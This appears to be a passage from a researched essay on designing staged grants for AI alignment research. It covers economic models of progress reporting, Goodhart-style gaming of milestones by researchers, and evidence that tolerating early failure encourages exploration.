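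Green and Taylor also find that the funder benefits from making progress reports slightly burdensome to submit, for example by requiring paperwork. The burden is the same for true and false reports, but researchers with real progress may finish the project before they have to file one. The funder also does better if the first stage takes somewhat longer than the second. This can conflict with the earlier advice to begin with a quick check that might show the agenda won't work. For an agenda that may not work at all, the quick check usually matters more than a longer first stage.

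The order of soft and hard deadlines depends on what the researcher knows. Madsen (2022), in *Designing Deadlines*, considers an expert who has private information about a project of uncertain scope and wants to stay employed. When the organisation can also learn from the project's output, the best deadline is hard at first and softens as performance declines.

### More time for an early success

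Wolf drops the assumption that the project can work, but assumes that everyone can see both successes. The funder can't see how hard the researchers are working.

Even without this problem, the funder should continue funding for longer when the researcher reaches a milestone sooner. Suppose, as before, that milestones arrive at a rate of 0.6 per year if the agenda is workable and 0.3 if it is not. The probability that the agenda is workable is then 30% if the milestone comes at six months and 17% if it comes at three years. If a workable agenda then yields a £10 million breakthrough at a rate of 0.25 per year, the funder should be willing to pay for another 6.4 years without results in the first case and 3.4 years in the second.

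Hidden effort strengthens the case for rewarding early success. If the researchers slack off, they reach the milestone later, and the funder becomes pessimistic about the agenda. The researchers know they caused the delay, so they remain more optimistic. The funder therefore thinks it has to offer a larger bonus for the final success to keep anyone working, and the researchers are more likely to earn that bonus than it realises. Slacking off therefore benefits them unless an early success is worth more to them than a late one.

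The cheapest way to reward an early success is with more time. In Wolf's model, the bonuses needed to keep people working are so expensive that a funder concerned only with the second stage would end it after half the efficient time. Extending the second stage gives the researchers a better chance of a bonus and recovers some of the research that would be lost by ending it early. When the first success comes later, the reward should include less extra time and more immediate payment.

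If another team could do the second stage, Wolf's funder would set two dates for the first stage. Researchers who succeed before the earlier date continue with the project. Those who succeed between the two dates receive a payment and hand the project to the other team. If nobody has succeeded by the later date, the project ends. The funder replaces the first team because the prospect of running the second stage is part of what makes slacking off attractive, not because it doubts the team's ability.

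For the example grant, the funder could promise three more years if the researchers pass the milestone within nine months and 18 months if they pass it by the first gate. If they pass it later, the funder could pay them for the result and reconsider who should continue the work. The case for replacing the team depends on the milestone being informative about the agenda, and in Wolf's model it disappears if the two stages are unrelated. Extra time for early success is easier to apply than replacement, which also requires a second team that can use the first team's ideas. Such a team may not exist for an agenda that only two people fully understand.

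Wolf finds that under this contract researchers would have no reason to hide a success, even if they could. The result is therefore also useful when progress is private, although the model doesn't cover researchers who claim a success they haven't had.

### When researchers choose what to report

Applicants often propose their own milestones. Senkov (2022), in *Setting Interim Deadlines to Persuade*, considers researchers who fully control reporting and can commit to a schedule before the work starts. The project again has two stages, and it becomes worthless if the researchers don't finish it by an outside deadline. The funder can stop funding at any time, while the researchers want the money to last as long as possible.

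If the project looks attractive at the outset, the researchers promise only to tell the funder when they have finished, possibly after a delay. They offer an interim deadline, a date on which they will tell the funder if the first stage is incomplete, only if the funder would otherwise refuse to start. They set that deadline as late as the funder will accept.

The researchers offer to report that the first stage is incomplete only when promising to report that the project is finished isn't enough. Reporting an incomplete first stage ends a grant that might still have succeeded, whereas reporting a finished project ends only spending that would no longer achieve anything.

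Suppose the project costs £200,000 a year, each stage takes a year on average, and the result will be useless after three years. If the finished project is worth more than about £437,000, the researchers offer no interim deadline. If it is worth less than about £410,000, the funder wouldn't start even if it could see the progress. At £425,000, the funder would like to stop after about 10 months if the first stage is incomplete, but the researchers offer a deadline at about 23 months. The researchers offer a deadline only in a narrow range of values in this example, so a funder that waits for applicants to propose one will rarely get it.

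Offering an interim deadline therefore suggests that the project needed one to attract funding. In the model, the funder learns nothing new from the offer, because both sides begin with the same information. In practice, applicants usually know more than the funder, so the offer could be informative, but its meaning is less clear because they may either have doubts or be confident of meeting the deadline.

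An early deadline is more reassuring than a late one, because researchers who only wanted to prolong their funding would give themselves longer. The founders of developmental interpretability, for example, gave themselves six months to find out whether their agenda was promising.

Senkov's result depends on the researchers setting the terms. A grantmaker can usually ask for a report on a particular date, and it should choose that date before reading the applicants' proposal. In the example, it would ask at month 10 whether the first stage was complete, instead of accepting month 23 as the reporting date.

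### Rewards that don't depend on reports

Li's model is closer to an exploratory grant in one way, because nobody knows at the start whether the project is good. In each period, work may produce a success that everyone can verify. It may also produce a finding that only the researcher sees and that occurs only if the project is good. The finding has no value except as information.

If the funder knew about the researcher's progress, it could continue a project it would otherwise end. It could also offer a smaller bonus for success, since someone who expects to succeed needs less encouragement. But the smaller bonus gives the researcher a reason to keep the progress secret.

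One of Li's numerical examples fits an 18-month grant if each period is half a year and half a year of work costs the researchers £100,000 in effort. The project has a 75% chance of being good. A good project has a 50% chance of success in each half-year and a 10% chance of producing a finding, while a bad one has a 10% chance of success and never produces findings. If the funder could see findings, it would offer a bonus of £368,000 for a success in the first 18 months and cut the bonus to £200,000 once a finding arrived. If only the researcher could see them, a researcher who made a finding in the first six months would keep quiet about it and continue working for the larger bonus.

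Li proves that the funder cannot do better than to announce one schedule of bonuses in advance and ignore reports. In this example, a success earns £357,000 in the first half-year, £361,000 in the second, £368,000 in the third and £200,000 at any later time. After 18 months, researchers with a finding expect to earn £100,000, half the bonus, which just covers their effort, so they are willing to continue. Those without a finding put their chance of success in the next half-year at 21%, so they expect to earn only £42,000 and stop. Whether the work continues therefore depends on what the researchers know, even though they never have to report it.

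The hope of making a finding early is itself a reason to work, because someone who does can spend the remaining months working for a large bonus with much better odds. That hope weakens as the first 18 months run out, so the bonus rises over that period to compensate.

In this model, the funder gains nothing if researchers can prove that a finding is real, because its problem comes entirely from hidden findings. Li gives a formal mathematical proof as an example of evidence that nobody could fake, but researchers could still hold it back. A funder that accepts only computer-checked proofs will avoid false claims but shouldn't expect to hear about true results any sooner.

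Li compares the contract with NIH practice. The NIH requires annual progress reports and uses them to decide whether funding continues, but it generally sets the amount for each year when it first makes the award. As in Li's model, a more exciting report doesn't earn more money. However, NIH staff use the reports to decide whether a project continues, while Li's researchers decide for themselves. The NIH also pays research costs as they arise rather than a bonus for success. The comparison shows that a large funder can keep the amount it pays separate from the content of reports, but it doesn't test whether the reports are unnecessary.

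For the example grant, the funder could fix the budget at £200,000 for every year it might support the agenda, whatever the researchers report. It could also offer a prize for a specified result, and make the prize larger for the first 18 months than for later years. The fixed budget is easy to adopt and removes one reason to exaggerate or hide a finding. The prize could not replace the renewal decision, because Li's researchers stop voluntarily only when they lose money by continuing. People whose grant pays their salaries don't face that loss. In this respect they are more like Green and Taylor's researchers, who benefit from the funding itself and will leave only if the funder makes them.

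### Where the models fit alignment research badly

All four models include a final success that both the funder and the researcher can recognise. A theory of agents may not have one, since it might take years to learn whether the theory describes the AI systems that matter.

This is a serious problem for Green and Taylor's contract, which relies on the reward for finishing. Without that reward, researchers care only about how long the funding lasts, and the fixed period and probation last equally long on average. So researchers who have had a breakthrough have no reason to answer differently from those who haven't. The funder could reward a substitute, such as a correct prediction about a small neural network, but researchers might then pursue the substitute and neglect the theory.

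Many alignment researchers care about solving the problem, whereas Green and Taylor and Li assume that researchers care only about money and effort. Researchers who want to solve the problem need smaller rewards and are less likely to divert funds, but they may be no more willing to stop. Senkov finds the same pattern of reporting when researchers care only about success, because they don't bear the cost of the research and extra time can only improve their chances. A funder therefore shouldn't assume that dedicated researchers will volunteer bad news early.

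Researchers may also not know whether they have made progress. In the models with private progress, they can tell when a breakthrough or finding has arrived, so the funder only has to give them a reason to be honest. In conceptual work, they may sincerely believe in a finding that turns out to be worthless. Suppose researchers come to believe they have found a way round the obstacle in 80% of workable agendas and 50% of unworkable ones. Even an honest report then raises the probability that the agenda is workable only from 20% to 29%. Li shows that when findings can also arise in bad projects, the announced schedule remains close to the best available if such false alarms are rare, but they are unlikely to be rare among early conceptual results.

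Funders can seldom commit to ending grants at random. Green and Taylor know of no funder that openly states random deadlines. They see some resemblance in the vague warnings from NIH and the National Science Foundation that late reports may put funding at risk, but those warnings don't cover a lack of progress.

A random ending would also be hard to carry out. In Green and Taylor's model, both sides know that the project can work, so the funder would rather ignore a lottery outcome that ends the grant. The threat of a random ending is more credible for an agenda that may not work, because after a long time without results, the probability of success may be close to the stopping threshold anyway.

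Alignment researchers already face plenty of uncertainty about renewal, including long waits for a grantmaker's attention. Reporting a breakthrough doesn't remove the risk of non-renewal, as good performance would during probation. If anything, the uncertainty harms teams whether or not they have made progress.

Commitment matters for Li's contract too. If the funder can change its terms after hearing about a finding, it will offer the smallest bonus that keeps the researchers working. They can predict this, so they may never report the finding. Even an alignment funder that pays no bonuses might create a similar problem if it responds to good news by demanding faster results for the same money.

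A funder that can't make long-term promises has more to gain from making progress visible. *Optimal Project Management* (Bonatti, Cetemen and Toikka, 2026) studies a project whose progress towards a fixed target everyone can see, although only the researcher knows how much effort went into it. In its basic model, a series of short contracts works as well as a long one, and neither side has to make long-term commitments. An exploratory grant rarely has a fixed target, but some parts of it can come close to these conditions. For example, the researchers could share their working notes every month or write down a prediction before each experiment.

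Green and Taylor also describe a simpler contract without a lottery. Near the end of a grant, the funder asks whether the researchers have made the first breakthrough. If they say no, the funder ends the project and pays them as much as they would have gained by diverting the remaining money. With six months and £100,000 left in the example grant, the funder would pay them £50,000 and save the other £50,000.

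This is less efficient than probation, because researchers who might still have succeeded stop working. But an alignment funder could write it into a grant agreement as a guaranteed exit grant, paid if the researchers themselves recommend stopping. The amount might need to be larger for people who care about the agenda, since they would lose both their salaries and the chance to see whether it works.

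## How gate criteria get gamed

Researchers can mislead a funder without lying. For example, if they know that renewal depends on proving a certain lemma, they can spend the whole grant proving it and report the result truthfully, but the funder may still learn very little about whether the agenda is workable.

The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in a 1975 paper on monetary policy. He observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down when people try to use it to control something, which is now known as Goodhart's law. Campbell's law, which may be older, is the similar observation that the more people use a social statistic to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it.

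### Four ways a measure can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. In each, someone relies on an observable proxy for a goal they can't observe directly, such as finding workable agendas.

The simplest mechanism, called *regressional*, requires only a noisy score. Suppose a funder asks experts to score a hundred agendas and renews the top ten. Those ten are probably better than average, but lucky errors also raised their scores. If the true differences and the errors follow bell curves, an agenda's expected true lead over the average is its lead in the scores multiplied by the reliability of the scores. If the reliability is 0.26, the earlier estimate for the Austrian Science Fund, an agenda that one reviewer scores 20 points above average is expected to be only about five points above it.

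*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest kind of Goodhart failure to beat, because the funder can use Bayes' rule to work out how far to discount a high score. Choosing the top scorers still helps, but it may not if a few of the errors are enormous. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme differences in true quality, higher scores among the top scorers go with lower quality. Online attention might behave like this, since a few posts become famous for reasons unrelated to their merit. A funder can use such a measure to rule out the bottom half of its applicants, but it shouldn't give the most money to whoever scores highest.

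All of this can happen without anyone reacting to the score. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* makes the fair objection that it therefore doesn't resemble what Goodhart was describing.

*Extremal* failure happens when people push a measure beyond the range in which it was informative. Suppose a funder notices that, among its old grants, agendas that produced three lemmas a year turned out better than agendas that produced none. It offers to scale up whichever team proves the most. One team returns with 60, most of which an AI system derived from a single untested definition. No earlier grant came close to 60, so the old pattern is almost no evidence about this one. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this with a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for.

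In the *causal* variant, the funder itself makes the criterion unreliable by mistaking a correlate of quality for a cause. A good definition tends to attract outside users and to be useful for alignment, so outside use is a reasonable sign of quality. But if the funder makes outside use a milestone and pays for workshops to encourage it, more people will use the definition without it getting any better.

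The *adversarial* variant is deliberate gaming. Suppose the gate requires researchers to write down a prediction about a small neural network before they run the experiment. They could privately try a dozen networks, pick the one that fits their theory, write down the prediction and run the experiment again. Manheim and Garrabrant use the term "cobra effect" for cases where the incentive creates the behavior, after a story that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them. A gate could have this effect, because researchers who would never have hidden eleven failed experiments to publish a paper might do it to keep their jobs.

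### What the funder loses

The milestone in the earlier example was a lemma that 60% of workable agendas and 30% of the others would prove in time. Once grantees know that renewal depends on it, they work harder on the lemma, choose an easier version or bring in help. Suppose the rates rise to 80% and 70%. The likelihood ratio of a success falls from 2 to 1.14:

| | Workable agendas that meet it | Other agendas that meet it | Probability after a success | Probability after a failure |
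|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before grantees aim at it | 60% | 30% | 33% | 12.5% |
| After grantees aim at it | 80% | 70% | 22% | 14% |

A success now raises the funder's estimate that an agenda is workable only from 20% to 22%. In a hundred grants, successes double from 36 to 72, which may look like a good year, but only four of the 36 extra successes come from workable agendas. If the funder renews every grant that meets the milestone, it spends another £10.8 million to keep those four.

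Gaming reduces the value of the test even more. When r was 0.1, the funder could pay up to £147,000 for the original test, because a success justified several more years of funding. The same calculation gives about £10,000 for the gamed milestone.

Higher success rates are harmless if they rise in proportion. If workable agendas succeeded 80% of the time and unworkable ones 40%, a success would be as informative as before and a failure would be much more informative. The damage comes when the success rate of unworkable agendas gets closer to that of workable ones, and it has the most room to rise. A team whose theory is sound will often prove the lemma in the normal course of its work, whereas a team whose theory is failing has to make a special effort to prove it.

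That effort also takes time away from the main problem, so the absence of a breakthrough tells the funder less too.

### Drift without bad faith

Suppose the two researchers could spend the next part of their grant either testing whether their definition fits trained networks, which might take two years, or proving a lemma, which would take one. Their next gate is in 18 months, so they choose the lemma, and they can honestly say that it is useful groundwork. If they make the same choice before every gate, they may never find out whether the definition fits.

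A quick check that could show the agenda won't work is usually the best place to start. But short questions become a problem when researchers choose them mainly because they can answer them by the review date.

British universities provide large-scale evidence of something like this. Their government funding depends partly on a periodic assessment now called the Research Excellence Framework (REF). *Short-term incentives of research evaluations* (Groen-Xu, Bös and colleagues, 2023) examined about 3.6 million publications by UK researchers. Papers published just before an assessment deadline received substantially fewer citations and appeared in less influential journals, and the pattern reversed abruptly afterwards. Journals were also more likely to retract papers from just before a deadline, according to Queen Mary University of London's *REF pushes academics to churn out lower quality research,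 new study shows*. Quality varied more after the deadlines, perhaps because researchers were taking more risks. The same researchers published more steadily in the years they spent abroad.

Some of this may be timing. *Looming REF deadlines lead to a rush in publication*, an earlier analysis by Groen-Xu, Teixeira and colleagues, found that 35% more of the work universities submitted for assessment came out in the year before the 2007 deadline than in the year after. Papers from the year before had 12% fewer citations by 2016, despite having longer to collect them. Steven Hill, then head of research policy at England's university funding council, replied in Times Higher Education that these figures covered only submitted articles, and that the evidence on total output was much less compelling. Universities might also prefer older papers that have already proved popular, which would make the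 older submissions look better. Groen-Xu and her co-authors answered that this couldn't explain why papers from before the deadline appeared in weaker journals, because a university knows how influential a journal is whenever it submits a paper.

The rush before the deadline was greatest in slow fields such as history. It was also greater in departments that relied less on the funding at stake, so it is hard to explain by money alone. People may just hurry to finish work when a deadline approaches. A funder therefore can't rely on choosing honest or idealistic grantees to prevent drift.

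### Rewarding one task among several

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains why an employer might ignore even a good measure of performance. Its main example is a teacher who can spend time on basic skills, which tests measure, or on curiosity and clear thinking, which they don't. Extra pay for test scores makes the teacher work harder on basic skills, partly by spending less time on curiosity and clear thinking.

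Let B₁ be the value to the employer of another hour on the measured task and B₂ the value of another hour on the unmeasured one. Let k be the number of hours the worker takes from the unmeasured task for each extra hour on the measured one. If the measure is perfectly accurate, the best bonus per hour of measured work is

B₁ − k × B₂

Suppose an hour on lemmas is worth £100 to the funder, an hour on definitions is worth £150, and each extra hour on lemmas takes half an hour from definitions. The best bonus for an hour on lemmas is then £25, because the funder gains £100 of work on lemmas but loses £75 of work on definitions. If an hour on definitions is worth £200, the best bonus is zero. Noise in the measure reduces any positive bonus further, because it makes the worker's income riskier.

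Holmstrom and Milgrom get a starker result for a builder renovating a house. The owner can check whether the builder finishes on time but can't measure care, and the job is worthless without it. An hour spent on speed tires the builder as much as an hour spent on care. Even the smallest bonus for finishing on time therefore shifts all of the builder's effort to speed, so the owner does best to pay a fixed price.

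Fixed pay works here only because the builder is willing to do some work without a bonus and has no preference about how to divide it. That assumption seems reasonable for many alignment researchers, who chose the field because they care about the problem.

If the number of lemmas decides whether an alignment grant is renewed at the gate, the grant contains a very large bonus for lemmas, even though the salary itself is fixed.

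Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest dividing the work so that one person does the tasks that are easy to measure and another does the rest. In the example, one researcher could run experiments and prove lemmas under firm milestones, while the other worked on definitions with guaranteed funding. However, the person choosing the definitions would then have less direct contact with the evidence that the definitions don't work. Under the same theory, limits on outside work should be stricter when the main job is hard to measure. A funder of conceptual research might therefore get more from asking researchers to work on the project full time than from adding another milestone.

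### Dressing up results before the next round

Paying in stages lets a funder stop funding a project, which gives grantees a reason to make their work look good. Cornelli and Yosha (2003), in *Stage Financing and the Role of Convertible Securities*, study this in venture capital, where an entrepreneur who knows that the investor may abandon the project has an incentive for "window dressing", or inflating the project's short-term performance.

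Even a small increase in the chance of renewal can make gaming a criterion worthwhile. A month of the two researchers' time costs the example grant about £17,000. If they spend that month on a polished demonstration that raises their chance of a £300,000 renewal by ten percentage points, they gain £30,000 in expected funding. They would have a financial reason to do this even if the demonstration contributed nothing to the research.

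Cornelli and Yosha's remedy is convertible debt, a loan that the investor can exchange for a share of the company. *Stage Financing and the Role of Convertible Debt*, an earlier version of their paper, explains that inflated results make the investor less likely to close the company but more likely to convert the loan. Conversion takes some of the entrepreneur's profit, so the entrepreneur has a reason not to exaggerate.

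Alignment grants have no shares to convert, but a funder could make reporting good news risky in another way. For example, if the researchers report that they have got round the main obstacle, the funder could pay an outside expert to spend a week trying to prove them wrong. This would mostly deter teams that doubted their own claim.

### Evidence from research measures

In the best-known case of a research measure going wrong, the Australian government began in 1995 to distribute some university research funding by number of publications, regardless of quality. Butler (2004), in *What Happens When Funding Is Linked to Publication Counts?*, calculated that a journal article was worth A$761 to a university in 1996 and A$3,307 by 2002.

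Between 1989–93 and 1996–2000, Australian universities' share of the world's papers rose in every tier of scientific journals, but most in the weakest:

| Journals, by average citations per paper | Increase in Australian universities' share |
|---|---|
| Top quarter | 28% |
| Second quarter | 15% |
| Third quarter | 55% |
| Bottom quarter | 100% |

Butler found no similar turning point in Australian hospitals, government agencies or the national research organisation, none of which had such a formula. New universities accounted for less than a third of the growth, and staff numbers had not risen faster than before. These findings are good evidence that universities responded to the count.

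The evidence that research got worse is weaker. Butler (2003), in *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications*, reported that Australia fell from sixth to tenth among 11 countries in citation impact. But this happened between 1988 and 1993, before the national formula included publication counts, so the formula is unlikely to have caused it. Some universities had already begun to manage research output more closely, which might have contributed.

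van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandstrom (2017), in *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?*, repeated the analysis with longer data and rejected Butler's conclusion. They found that both the quantity and the quality of Australian research had improved, and had trouble finding the decline even when they reconstructed Butler's data. Reviewing research on similar schemes elsewhere, Checchi and colleagues (2019) report that output generally rises, though it is hard to isolate the cause, and that there is no robust consensus about quality.

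A funder that counts papers should expect more papers, but can't be sure they will be worse. That doesn't make the count a good gate criterion. The gate decision depends on whether the agenda is workable, and the count could become less useful for judging that even if average quality rose.

Spain instead paid bonuses for papers in roughly the top third of journals, and output rose there too, as the authorities wanted. But weighting papers by journal quality creates a problem for unusual work.

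Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan describe the problem in a VoxEU column based on a study they later published in 2017. They tracked citations over 14 years to about 1.06 million papers published in 2001. They counted a paper as novel if its references combined journals that no earlier paper had combined, and as highly novel if it was in the top 1% of its field on this measure. Highly novel papers had 40% higher odds of being among the 1% most cited in their field and year, but they appeared in journals with impact factors 18% lower than those of the journals that published comparable papers.

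In their first three years, highly novel papers were less likely than ordinary ones to be among the most cited, and they pulled ahead only from the fourth year. Moderately novel papers took at least nine years to pull ahead. A funder with 18-month grants that looked at citations would reach its second gate after three years, when the most original work was still behind. It would therefore select against novelty even if no grantee tried to game the criteria. New combinations of journals are only a rough measure of originality, and alignment research may spread faster than the average paper from 2001, but the delay would have to be much shorter for citations to be useful at an 18-month gate.

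Companies have had related trouble with gates for new products. Sethi and Iqbal (2008), in *Stage-Gate Controls, Learning Failure, and Adverse Effect on Novel New Products*, surveyed 120 projects that used Stage-Gate, in which managers review a product between development stages. Where managers repeatedly enforced strict, objective criteria, projects became less flexible and teams failed to learn. For novel products, this failure was associated with poorer sales. Inflexibility hurt learning more when the surrounding technology was changing quickly, as AI is now.

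Managers sometimes make a gate less strict by letting a project through on conditions, but Sethi and Iqbal found that this didn't help. Their evidence is a survey, so part of the correlation may arise because managers applied stricter criteria to projects that were already in trouble. It still suggests that the criteria can do harm by locking in the question too early, even if everyone meets them honestly.

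### Defences and what they cost

Using several kinds of evidence makes gaming harder because grantees have to distort all of them. Suppose a team meets three independent milestones, each with a likelihood ratio of 2. The probability that its agenda is workable rises from 20% to 67%. If the team gamed one milestone as in the earlier example, the true figure is 53%, so the milestones are still informative. If it gamed all three, the figure is only 27%.

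More measures also mean more reporting and more targets to aim at. The economist Baccini notes that different indicators produce different kinds of bad behavior, so adding indicators can add problems as well as remove them. If all three milestones reward finished, countable work, nobody has a stronger reason to improve the definitions. The best measures to add are results that researchers can't easily produce on demand, such as an outsider using the theory for an unrelated purpose.

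A funder can also publish its criteria but withhold the reviewers' names. Grantees then know what counts as progress but can't tailor the work to one person's taste. The reviewers can also choose which claims to examine. If three of a team's ten claims are hollow, a reviewer who checks two at random has a 53% chance of catching at least one.

Keeping reviewers anonymous is difficult in a field where only a handful of people can judge a given agenda, because the grantees will guess who they are. Anonymity also prevents the long conversations that conceptual work often needs. In the 2016 review of MIRI, a written summary exposed serious misunderstandings on both sides, and an anonymous reviewer would have had more trouble clearing them up.

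Giving credit for documented failure addresses drift directly, because researchers can risk asking the two-year question if a well-explained negative answer counts in their favor. But if any dead end earns credit, a team can pick an approach it expects to fail and write a careful report about it. The funder can prevent some of this by asking in advance which approach the team thinks is most likely to work, and giving credit only for testing that one. The credit should go to the researchers and not the agenda, since a dead end is evidence against the agenda. In practice, the funder would be more willing to fund the same researchers on another question.

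Replacing scores with judgement leaves grantees without a fixed number to aim at. A grantmaker who reads the work can notice that a lemma is a weakened version of the original, or that the researchers have avoided the hard part. But judgement takes far more of the grantmaker's time, and experts often disagree about conceptual work. It also gives grantees a new target, the grantmaker's opinion of them, and they may put effort into conferences and friendly updates instead of research. Judgement can also disadvantage unusual work. Baccini cites evidence that British research assessment, which relied entirely on peer review, hindered work across disciplines in management studies.

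Finally, a funder can hold fewer gates. It then gives up a chance to stop early, but that chance is sometimes worth nothing. Suppose r is 0.25 and the researchers reach month 18 without a breakthrough or a proof of the lemma. If they weren't aiming at the lemma, another 18 months of funding is worth about £280,000 and costs £300,000, so the funder should end the grant. If they were aiming at it, missing it is weaker evidence against the project, and another 18 months is worth about £321,000. The funder should then renew whether or not they prove the lemma. Because the gate takes up the researchers' time without affecting the decision, the funder should find a better milestone or skip the gate.

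Longer grants won't necessarily reduce window dressing. *Manipulation and Fraud with Staged Financing* (2015) finds that total manipulation over two short funding rounds can be higher or lower than under long-term finance. Having fewer gates also makes each one more important to the grantee.

Groen-Xu argues that researchers with too much time may slack off or cling to ambitious projects that have stalled, while those with too little may stick to "low-hanging fruit". She and her co-authors recommend different intervals for different fields, and an alignment funder could likewise vary the interval by agenda. Six months was long enough for the founders of developmental interpretability to plan a meaningful first test, but a team checking a theory of agents against trained networks might need two years before the funder could learn anything from a gate.

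## Whether tolerating early failure produces better research

A strict gate can stop researchers from trying an idea at all. In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked the two that built on his earlier work and advised him to drop the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. Capecchi put almost all his effort into the third. Within four years he had strong evidence that it worked, and the review of his renewal began, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." He later shared a Nobel Prize for the resulting techniques. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009), which tells this story, quotes Capecchi's view that his funding would have ended abruptly if he had failed.

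One famous gamble is weak evidence, because we rarely hear about researchers who ignored similar advice and failed. But economists have studied whether people explore more when an early failure won't end their funding.

### Why a funder might pay for failure

*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) models a researcher who works for two periods. In each, the researcher can use an established method, try a new one or do very little. The funder sees only whether each period ends in success or failure. *Exploitation* means using the established method in both periods, while *exploration* means trying the new method first and returning to the established one only if the new one fails.

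Suppose each period is a year and the established method succeeds half the time. The new method has a 35% chance of being sound, in which case it always succeeds, and otherwise it never does.

| | Exploitation | Exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Success in the first year | 50% | 35% |
| Success in the second year | 50% | 67.5% |
| Success in both years | 25% | 35% |
| Expected number of successes | 1 | 1.025 |

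Trying a new method is slightly better overall than using the established one, but more likely to fail in the first year. If the funder pays the same for every success, and the new method takes a little more effort, that is enough to deter the researcher from trying it. If the funder also ends the grant after a bad first year, the established method looks even safer.

Manso calculates the cheapest payments that would get the researcher to explore. The funder pays nothing for a success in the first year, because the established method is more likely than exploration to produce one. It pays for two successes in a row, and for a success that follows a failure, so that the researcher keeps working after failing. A researcher who fails and then succeeds therefore earns more than one who succeeds and then fails.

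Sometimes the funder should even pay for a first-year failure, depending on whether that failure or two successes is the better sign that the researcher explored. In the example, exploration makes two successes 1.4 times as likely and a first-year failure 1.3 times as likely, so the funder relies on the bonus for two successes. If the established method instead works 80% of the time and the new one has a 70% chance of always working, exploration makes a first-year failure 1.5 times as likely but two successes only 1.1 times as likely. If the researcher is still tempted to play safe, paying for the failure is then cheaper than relying on the bonus for two successes. The funder also has to offer a later bonus, or the researcher could collect the payment by doing nothing.

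To motivate exploitation, the funder can pay for each success as it comes, and short contracts work as well as long ones. Threatening to end the funding after an early failure also helps, because researchers are more likely to fail early if they slack off or experiment.

When a funder wants exploration, the threat of termination helps if the researcher is mainly tempted to slack off, but hurts if the researcher is mainly tempted to play it safe. In the second case, the funder should promise to continue even in some situations where it will later want to stop. A funder that can promise only one year at a time may get no exploration, because rewarding success in the first year leads the researcher to play it safe and rewarding failure leads the researcher to do nothing.

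Researchers also have to believe the promise that failure will be tolerated. Manso describes a team at Bank of America that tested new services in 25 branches. Its target failure rate was 30%, but only 10% of its experiments failed in the first year. The team's leader explained that they were trying to win over the rest of the bank and couldn't do so if they failed too often.

Researchers still need feedback when funders tolerate early failure. In Manso's model, exploration requires this feedback to be prompt, because a researcher who doesn't know that the new method has failed can't switch. An alignment funder could review the work to give advice, without using the review to decide whether to continue the grant.

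The funder has to use such indirect incentives because it can't see which method the researcher chose. Manso notes that if the funder has even a noisy sign of that choice, it should pay partly for the attempt. This is another reason to give credit for well-explained failures.

### The lemonade experiment

*Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (Ederer and Manso, 2013) tested these ideas with a computer game in which people ran a lemonade stand for 20 rounds. In each round they chose a location, a price, a color and the amounts of lemon and sugar. In a letter, the previous manager recommended a recipe that had worked well in the business district and mentioned never having tried another location. The best location was the school, but anyone who moved there had to make large changes to at least two other choices just to match the old profit.

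| Pay scheme | Choices outside the business district, rounds 1–10 | Subjects at the school in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 60% | 60% |
| Half of all profits | 51% | 40% |
| Half of the profits from rounds 11–20 | 82% | 80% |
| The same, but the game ends after round 10 if profits are too low | 47% | 45% |
| The same, with compensation if the game ends early | 59% | 65% |

Subjects who earned nothing for the first ten rounds and were paid for the last ten explored the most and ended up with the highest average profits. Subjects on a fixed wage explored too, but less systematically. Only 55% of them kept careful records of what they had tried, compared with 82% of the first group.

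The threat of an early end removed most of this benefit, and compensation restored some of it. The 45% and 65% figures exclude people whose game ended early, who made up 18% and 27% of their groups. When Ederer and Manso counted everyone's location after round 10, the threat was still clearly harmful, but the benefit of compensation was no longer statistically significant.

The pay scheme might have worked partly as a hint that exploring was a good idea. To check, Ederer and Manso showed another group two schemes and had each person roll a die to decide which one they got. Of those who got the scheme that paid only for the last ten rounds, 69% finished at the school, compared with 39% of those who got a share of all profits.

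The harm from the threat also depended on the profit target. The experimenters chose one that people could reach without exploring, so playing safe was a good way to avoid termination. A funder that demands three lemmas by month 18 similarly encourages researchers to play safe. It could instead require a completed test of the central definition and accept any result, which would give researchers no reason to avoid the test.

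Tolerating early failure can also be wasteful when the uncertain option is unlikely to work. In a second game, 30 people chose between a familiar option, an uncertain one and doing nothing. When the uncertain option had a 35% chance of being good, 24 of them tried it first if they were paid only for the second round, compared with nine if they were paid for both. When the chance was only 5%, 17 of the 30 did nothing in the first round if they were paid only for the second, and an employer would have earned more by paying for both. An alignment agenda might also have only a 5% chance of working, but its success could be worth far more than that of safe work, whereas in the game a success was worth the same from either option.

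*Replication of “Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?”* (Huang, 2025) is a registered attempt to repeat this result with at least 379 subjects in China and 144 in the United States. The registry still listed it as ongoing in March 2026.

### Howard Hughes investigators

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American non-profit, funds biologists on terms close to those Manso recommends. It usually appoints them for five years, lets them change direction and is lenient at the first review. If it drops someone, it keeps paying them for two years while they look for other funding. An NIH grant typically lasts three to five years and pays for a particular project, and the NIH is less forgiving of failure when it decides whether to renew.

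Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists in the same fields who had won early-career prizes but still needed NIH money to run their laboratories. The HHMI scientists already had better records, so a simple comparison would have overstated the programme's effect. The economists asked HHMI's administrators what they looked for and estimated each scientist's chance of appointment from influential papers, NIH funding, gender, career age and other characteristics. They dropped 49 people who had no good counterpart in the other group, gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled HHMI scientists, and compared how output changed after the appointments.

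On this comparison, an HHMI appointment increased a scientist's papers by 39%, papers in the most-cited 5% by 55%, and papers in the most-cited 1% by 97%. HHMI scientists also published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment, and their topics changed more. These results are what one would expect if they were taking more risks.

HHMI scientists produced roughly as much as similar prize winners for about three years, and began to pull ahead only after four or five. A funder that compared the two groups at 18 months, or even at three years, would have seen no reason to prefer HHMI's terms.

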